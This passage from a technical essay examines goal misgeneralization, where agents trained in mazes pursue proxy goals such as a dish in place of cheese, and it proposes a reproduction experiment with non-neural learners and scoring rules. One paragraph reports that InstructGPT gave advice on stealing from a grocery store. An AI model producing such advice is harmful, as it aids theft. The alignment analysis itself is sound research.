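Suau also shows that a detail of the learning rule can affect what a network ignores. Many methods train a policy on the *advantage* of an action, which is its value minus the average value at that point. For an agent that attends only to location, the average next to the door is 0.695. Going right with the key has an advantage of 1 − 0.695 = 0.305, and going right without it has an advantage of 0 − 0.695 = −0.695. The rare mistake therefore changes the policy more than twice as much as the common success. If training uses the plain values instead, the update for the success is multiplied by 1 and the update for the mistake by 0, so training does nothing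 to discourage the mistake.

In all three environments, networks trained on advantages did well in both the original and the altered versions, while networks trained on plain values did badly in the altered ones. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch of data, which removes this benefit. Suau suspects that this explains PPO's failures in the earlier paper. The rewards and the kind of network were the same in each case, and only the learning rule differed.

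### How bias picks a goal

The first theorem shows that training may accept a policy with the wrong goal. It doesn't predict which policy training will find, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out inductive bias. Brown and Young tried to predict this for neural networks, and their rule is simple enough to use without a neural network.

Researchers trained 298 agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with another object. Afterwards, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Each agent had 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

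Training hadn't rewarded the agents for ranking these objects consistently. To test whether they did so anyway, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents behaved as if they had stable preferences that the rewards hadn't determined, rather than simply being confused by unfamiliar objects.

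Brown and Young attribute the agents' general preference for shape over colour to the convolutional networks they used. Their model gives each feature a strength, and each pair of features an overlap, which is positive if learning to value one also raises the value of the other. For example, the strength is 8.88 for a cross, 4.52 for red and 3.50 for a diamond. If K is the table of strengths and overlaps, and φ lists an object's features, then training on a goal g from a neutral start gives another object x the value

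value of x / value of g = (φₓ · K φ_g) / (φ_g · K φ_g)

For an agent trained on a red cross, the overlap between the two features is −0.41. The bottom of the fraction is 8.88 + 4.52 − 2 × 0.41 = 12.58. A cross in no particular colour gets (8.88 − 0.41) / 12.58, or about 0.67 of the goal's value, which leaves 0.33 for red. The same calculation for other training histories gives:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
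|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | – |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | – | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |

The first two rows match what Brown and Young observed. Their agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while their agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Agents therefore prefer shape to color on average, but not for every shape.

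In the third row, the agent already values red after the first stage, so a red cross is worth 0.42 before the second stage begins. That leaves only 0.58 to learn, and the cross gets too small a share of it to overtake red. An agent that ends its training on a red cross may therefore prefer crosses or red things, depending on what came before. Brown and Young also found that features from the first stage kept their value in their agents, and that a feature common to both stages made the agent value the new one less.

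The model uses only 57 numbers for all 298 agents, whose networks each had 4.8 million parameters. It predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases, again excluding near-ties, compared with 77.3% for a version that ignored everything before the last stage of training. The calculation needs no network, since it only divides credit among features that appear together. The learner in the corridor that gave equal weights to "cheese here" and "right end" divided credit in this way between two features of equal strength. However, the model's strengths were fitted to the behaviour of one kind of network in one kind of maze, and another learner would have different ones.

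Even networks of the same kind can have different biases. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who found that preferences depended mainly on colour channels, trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds to reach a yellow line on a black background. When offered a red line and a green one, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. They also trained 512 agents to find a white line, and exactly one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, a preference that a researcher training ten agents would probably have missed.

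How a designer presents the inputs can matter as much as the learner. In the game with cheese on a dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the network one grid showing where the cheese was and six identical grids showing where the dish was. They did this to encourage the agent to rely on the dish and so produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization.

Repeating an input feature can also change the goal learned without a neural network. Suppose the simple learner in the corridor receives the feature "cheese here" once and "right end" six times. In training, all seven features equal 1 in cell 4 and 0 everywhere else, so their weights rise together from 0 and stop at 1/7 each. This gives the cheese a weight of about 0.14 and the right end a total of about 0.86. With one copy of each feature, an exact planner using the learned reward went left from cell 1 to the cheese. With six copies of "right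 end", it goes right from every cell, although the training corridors and their rewards are the same.

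## Designing a reproduction attempt that could succeed or fail

A system can show goal misgeneralization only if it meets four conditions:

1. It has a component that someone or something chose for doing well on training data.
2. It uses that component again in deployment.
3. At least two candidates for the component fit the training data but lead to different behaviour in deployment.
4. The system stays competent after the change.

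Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to teach robust capabilities (roughly condition 4) and a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but diverges from it later (roughly condition 3). The trained networks they studied meet conditions 1 and 2 automatically, but a study without networks has to check those too. Even a system that meets all four conditions may not misgeneralize, because its learner may happen to choose the right candidate.

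### Removing one condition at a time

One of the games from Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows why each condition is needed. A mouse searches a 13 × 13 maze for cheese, which is always on a dish in training. Getting the cheese earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either object. Suppose an exact planner controls the mouse using a reward that was learned in these mazes and favours the dish. When the cheese and the dish are apart, the mouse takes the shortest route to the dish.

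| Condition removed | Change to the system | What the mouse does |
|---|---|---|
| Component chosen on training data | Give the planner the true reward | Goes to the cheese |
| Reuse in deployment | Erase the learned reward and fit a new one to the new maze before the mouse moves | Goes to the cheese |
| Several candidates | Separate the cheese and the dish in many training mazes | Goes to the cheese |
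| Competence | Swap the controls for left and right after training | Usually gets stuck, which is a capability failure |

The candidates don't have to fit the training data equally well. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and −1 each time a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters but gave no reward. Monsters were nearly always present in the 25-step training episodes, so an agent that always preferred shields did well, although its only positive rewards came from apples. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen mazes without monsters and did not make this mistake.

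### Approximation error is not the missing ingredient

An exact planner with a known world model can't misgeneralize, but making the planner less exact isn't enough to cause misgeneralization. Suppose the planner knows the true rules and the true reward, but starts value iteration with every square at 0 and stops after five sweeps. Squares more than five steps from the cheese still have a value of 0, so the mouse wanders at random until it is within six steps of the cheese, then goes straight there. It may reach the dish by chance on the way, but it never prefers the dish, because nothing in its calculation gives the dish any value.

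The planner with the learned reward plans exactly and goes to the dish every time. Learning from mazes where the cheese is always on the dish can produce an error that consistently favours the dish, whereas stopping a calculation early generally doesn't.

### One maze, one replacement at a time

The results given for the following proposed experiment are calculated, not measured. The experiment uses the dish game with a discount factor of 0.999, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did. It starts with the all-exact planner and replaces one part at a time.

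| Version | What it learns | What stays exact |
|---|---|---|
| All exact | Nothing | Everything |
| Learned reward | How much entering a square pays | Transition rules and planning |
| Learned dynamics | Whether entering a square makes the mouse eat the cheese | Movement, the reward for eating cheese, and planning |
| Learned evaluation | The value of each position | Rules and reward, with a search one step deep |
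| Learned policy | Which move to make, by imitating the exact planner in training | Nothing |
| Truncated planner | Nothing | Rules and reward, with only five sweeps |
| Neural agent | A policy, by reinforcement learning | Nothing |

In the dynamics version, the planner learns what makes the mouse eat the cheese but not how the mouse moves, because errors about movement mostly cause capability failures. The line between reward and dynamics is partly a convention, since a planner that predicts reward at the dish will take the same route as one that predicts the mouse will eat cheese there.

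Each learned part should be tested in two forms. The first is a weighted sum of two inputs, one for the cheese and one for the dish. For the reward, the inputs are "cheese here" and "dish here". For the policy, they are whether a move brings the mouse closer to the cheese and whether the move brings it closer to the dish. The second form is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, and it receives a fuller description of the maze. The weighted sum is simple enough to predict on paper, so running it mainly checks the code. The forest's output is hard to calculate in advance, so that test could succeed or fail.

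The all-exact planner removes unsolvable levels. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner game, randomly placed walls cut off the cheese in about 7% of the distinguishing levels. The neural agent is the positive control, trained in a setting where goal misgeneralization is known to occur.

### Changing the bias and the training levels

Suppose the weights in the reward's weighted sum start out small and random, and training gradually adjusts them. If the cheese is always on the dish, both weights get the same updates, so the difference between them never changes. A run that starts with 0.05 on the cheese and −0.05 on the dish ends with 0.55 and 0.45, and the mouse goes to the cheese. If the starting weights are swapped, the mouse goes to the dish. So about half of the runs should end up with each goal, even though the training data are the same.

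If the learner gets six copies of the dish input and one of the cheese input, most of the weight ends up on the dish, as it did on the right-hand end of the corridor, so practically every run goes to the dish. With six copies of the cheese input and one of the dish input, practically every run would go to the cheese. The experiment should include both of these settings and one with equal numbers of copies.

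The reproduction should also vary the share of training levels in which the cheese and the dish are apart, for example 0, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. For the weighted sum, this share determines how quickly training corrects a wrong weight. With six copies of the dish input and a step size of 0.1, the weight on the cheese overtakes the total weight on the dish after about 300 updates if the share is 1%, and after about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. These figures assume that each update averages over all the levels and that the learner sees the reward for both objects. If training stops after 1,000 updates, the mouse goes to the cheese when the share is 1% and to the dish when it is 0.1%.

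Results for neural networks similarly depend on the length of training. When 0.1% of the levels in the dish game were distinguishing, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse than most of the regret-based methods after 1.5 billion steps. A result for one share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the amount of training.

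The distance between the proxy and the goal also matters. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner, and found that the agents kept using the location as a proxy until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. But in CoinRun, Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to seek it everywhere. The distinguishing levels in the proposed experiment should place the cheese and the dish independently, anywhere in the maze, so that the effect of distance isn't confused with the effect of the share of distinguishing levels.

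### Sorting the runs

Each trained system faces the same 256 solvable test levels. The cheese and the dish are at least five steps from each other and from the mouse's starting square. Three scores, each from 0 to 1, describe the run:

- **Cheese score:** the mouse's return divided by the all-exact planner's return.
- **Dish score:** the share of levels in which the mouse finishes on the dish or within two steps of it.
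- **Competence score:** the share of levels in which the mouse comes within two steps of either object by a route no more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

The dish score counts nearby squares because, in the version with a learned evaluation, the mouse may stay beside the dish without touching it. That version's one-step search correctly predicts that entering the dish's square gives no reward.

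The competence score is necessary because the return barely drops when the mouse wanders. A mouse that finds the cheese by chance at step 100 still earns 0.999⁹⁹, or about 0.91. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly checked that their agents did well in ordinary levels and still reached the proxy in distinguishing ones, to avoid mistaking incompetence for a wrong goal.

These rules sort each run:

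| Label | Competence score | Cheese score | Dish score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | At least 0.9 | At least 0.9 | Any |
| Misgeneralized | At least 0.9 | Below 0.9 | At least 0.1 |
| Incapable | Any other combination | | |

A mouse that goes directly to whichever object is closer might score 0.5 for cheese, 0.5 for the dish and 1 for competence. It counts as misgeneralized, because "go to the nearest object" is also a proxy goal that fits the training data. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, so the researcher should set them before the first run and publish the scores with the labels.

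Two further checks make the labels more reliable. First, the researcher can run an exact planner rewarded for reaching the dish, to measure how often a mouse that ignores the cheese picks it up by accident. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin for a similar purpose. Second, Shah and colleagues' definition requires that a misgeneralizing system could have achieved the intended goal. To test this, the researcher can set the weight on the dish to zero, or briefly retrain the forest or the network, and see whether the mouse then gets the cheese.

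### How many runs

If the true rate of misgeneralization is p, the chance of seeing none in 60 independent runs is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

With no failures in 60 runs, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that if an event never occurs in n cases, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

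Sixty runs can easily miss a rare outcome. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one highly capable agent in 512 with an unusual preference, and a sample of 60 agents would have had only an 11% chance of including one like it. Brown and Young trained each of their 298 agents with a single seed, so their study is very informative about how preferences vary between training histories but can't bound the rate for any one history.

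Each seed should also set new starting weights, where the learner has them, and a new sample of training levels. A weighted sum that always starts at zero and trains on the same levels will give the same result 60 times, which amounts to one run. The positive control needs fewer runs, because it only has to show the failure reliably. In the dish game, one run of standard training took Abdel Sadek and colleagues about 40 minutes on a single GPU.

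### What each result would support

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The all-exact planner misses cheese that the mouse could reach | There is a bug or a false input, and the other results can't be trusted yet |
| The neural agent goes to the cheese | The levels may be unable to reveal the failure, so a null from another learner is weak evidence |
| The neural agent and a non-neural version both go to the dish | The failure doesn't require a neural network, and the replaced part is enough to produce it |
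| A non-neural version goes to the dish only when the inputs favour it | The failure doesn't require a network, and this learner's bias decides whether it appears |
| The random forests go to the cheese at every bias setting, while the neural agent goes to the dish | Something about networks may matter, at least in this maze |
| A non-neural version is incapable | Nothing about its goal; the task or the learner needs changing |
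| The truncated planner seeks the dish more often than chance would explain | Approximation error can produce a proxy goal after all, or the code has a bug |

The weighted sum shows how a null result can mislead. With six copies of the cheese input, a researcher would probably find no misgeneralization in 60 runs and could correctly report a rate below 5%. But the same learner, trained in the same mazes with the same rewards, would go to the dish in all 60 runs if it had six copies of the dish input instead. The null result is informative about the first setting, but it doesn't show that weighted sums are immune to misgeneralization.

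Varying the bias distinguishes between the two explanations. If a learner goes to the cheese only when the inputs favour the cheese, its bias explains the null result. If it still goes to the cheese when the inputs strongly favour the dish, and no training level separates the cheese from the dish, something else is preventing misgeneralization. The researcher would still have to find out what, since a random forest with a fuller description of the maze may have biases that copying one input doesn't overcome.

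The neural control and the forest need to receive the same number of copies of the dish's position. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their network one copy instead of six, even standard training was fairly robust to misgeneralization when only a small share of levels were distinguishing levels. Comparing a network that receives six copies with a forest that receives one would therefore exaggerate any difference between them.

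### Possibility and frequency

This maze could be criticized as rigged, because the researcher chooses a proxy, makes it match the goal perfectly in training, and copies an input until the learner prefers the proxy. Success would prove that goal misgeneralization can happen without a neural network, not that it happens often. Shah and colleagues concede that many of their examples were designed to show the failure, and so provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice.

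The complaint is valid when it comes to frequency. If the weighted sum misgeneralizes in 0%, 50% and 100% of runs at the three bias settings, the average of 50% reflects only the researcher's choice of settings. The lemma by Friedl and colleagues doesn't give a rate either, because it shows only that the failure is possible.

One clear case, however contrived, is enough to refute the claim that the failure requires a neural network. The flight-booking assistant, which has three weights and no network, is arguably such a case. With a rigged maze, we can also compare a planner directly with a network on the same levels and see which parts of the planner can contain the wrong goal.

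Failures that nobody designed are better evidence that the problem arises in ordinary work. Shah and colleagues describe two of their five main examples as found "in the wild": the agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres, and InstructGPT, a language model that gave advice on stealing from a grocery store. They aren't sure InstructGPT counts as goal misgeneralization, because the people rating its answers in training had been told to put helpfulness first. Even a clear case found by chance doesn't show how common the problem is, since nobody counted the systems that generalized correctly.

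Shah and colleagues suggest estimating the rate of goal misgeneralization by measuring what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause it when they change. In the maze, a researcher could list these features before training: the dish under the cheese, the density of the walls, the size of the maze, and the mouse's starting area. The researcher would then train each learner without copying any inputs, change one feature at a time, and sort the runs by the same rules. If 3 of 20 features caused the failure in forests and 4 of 20 did in networks, that would be some evidence that networks aren't unusually prone to it, at least in mazes of this kind.
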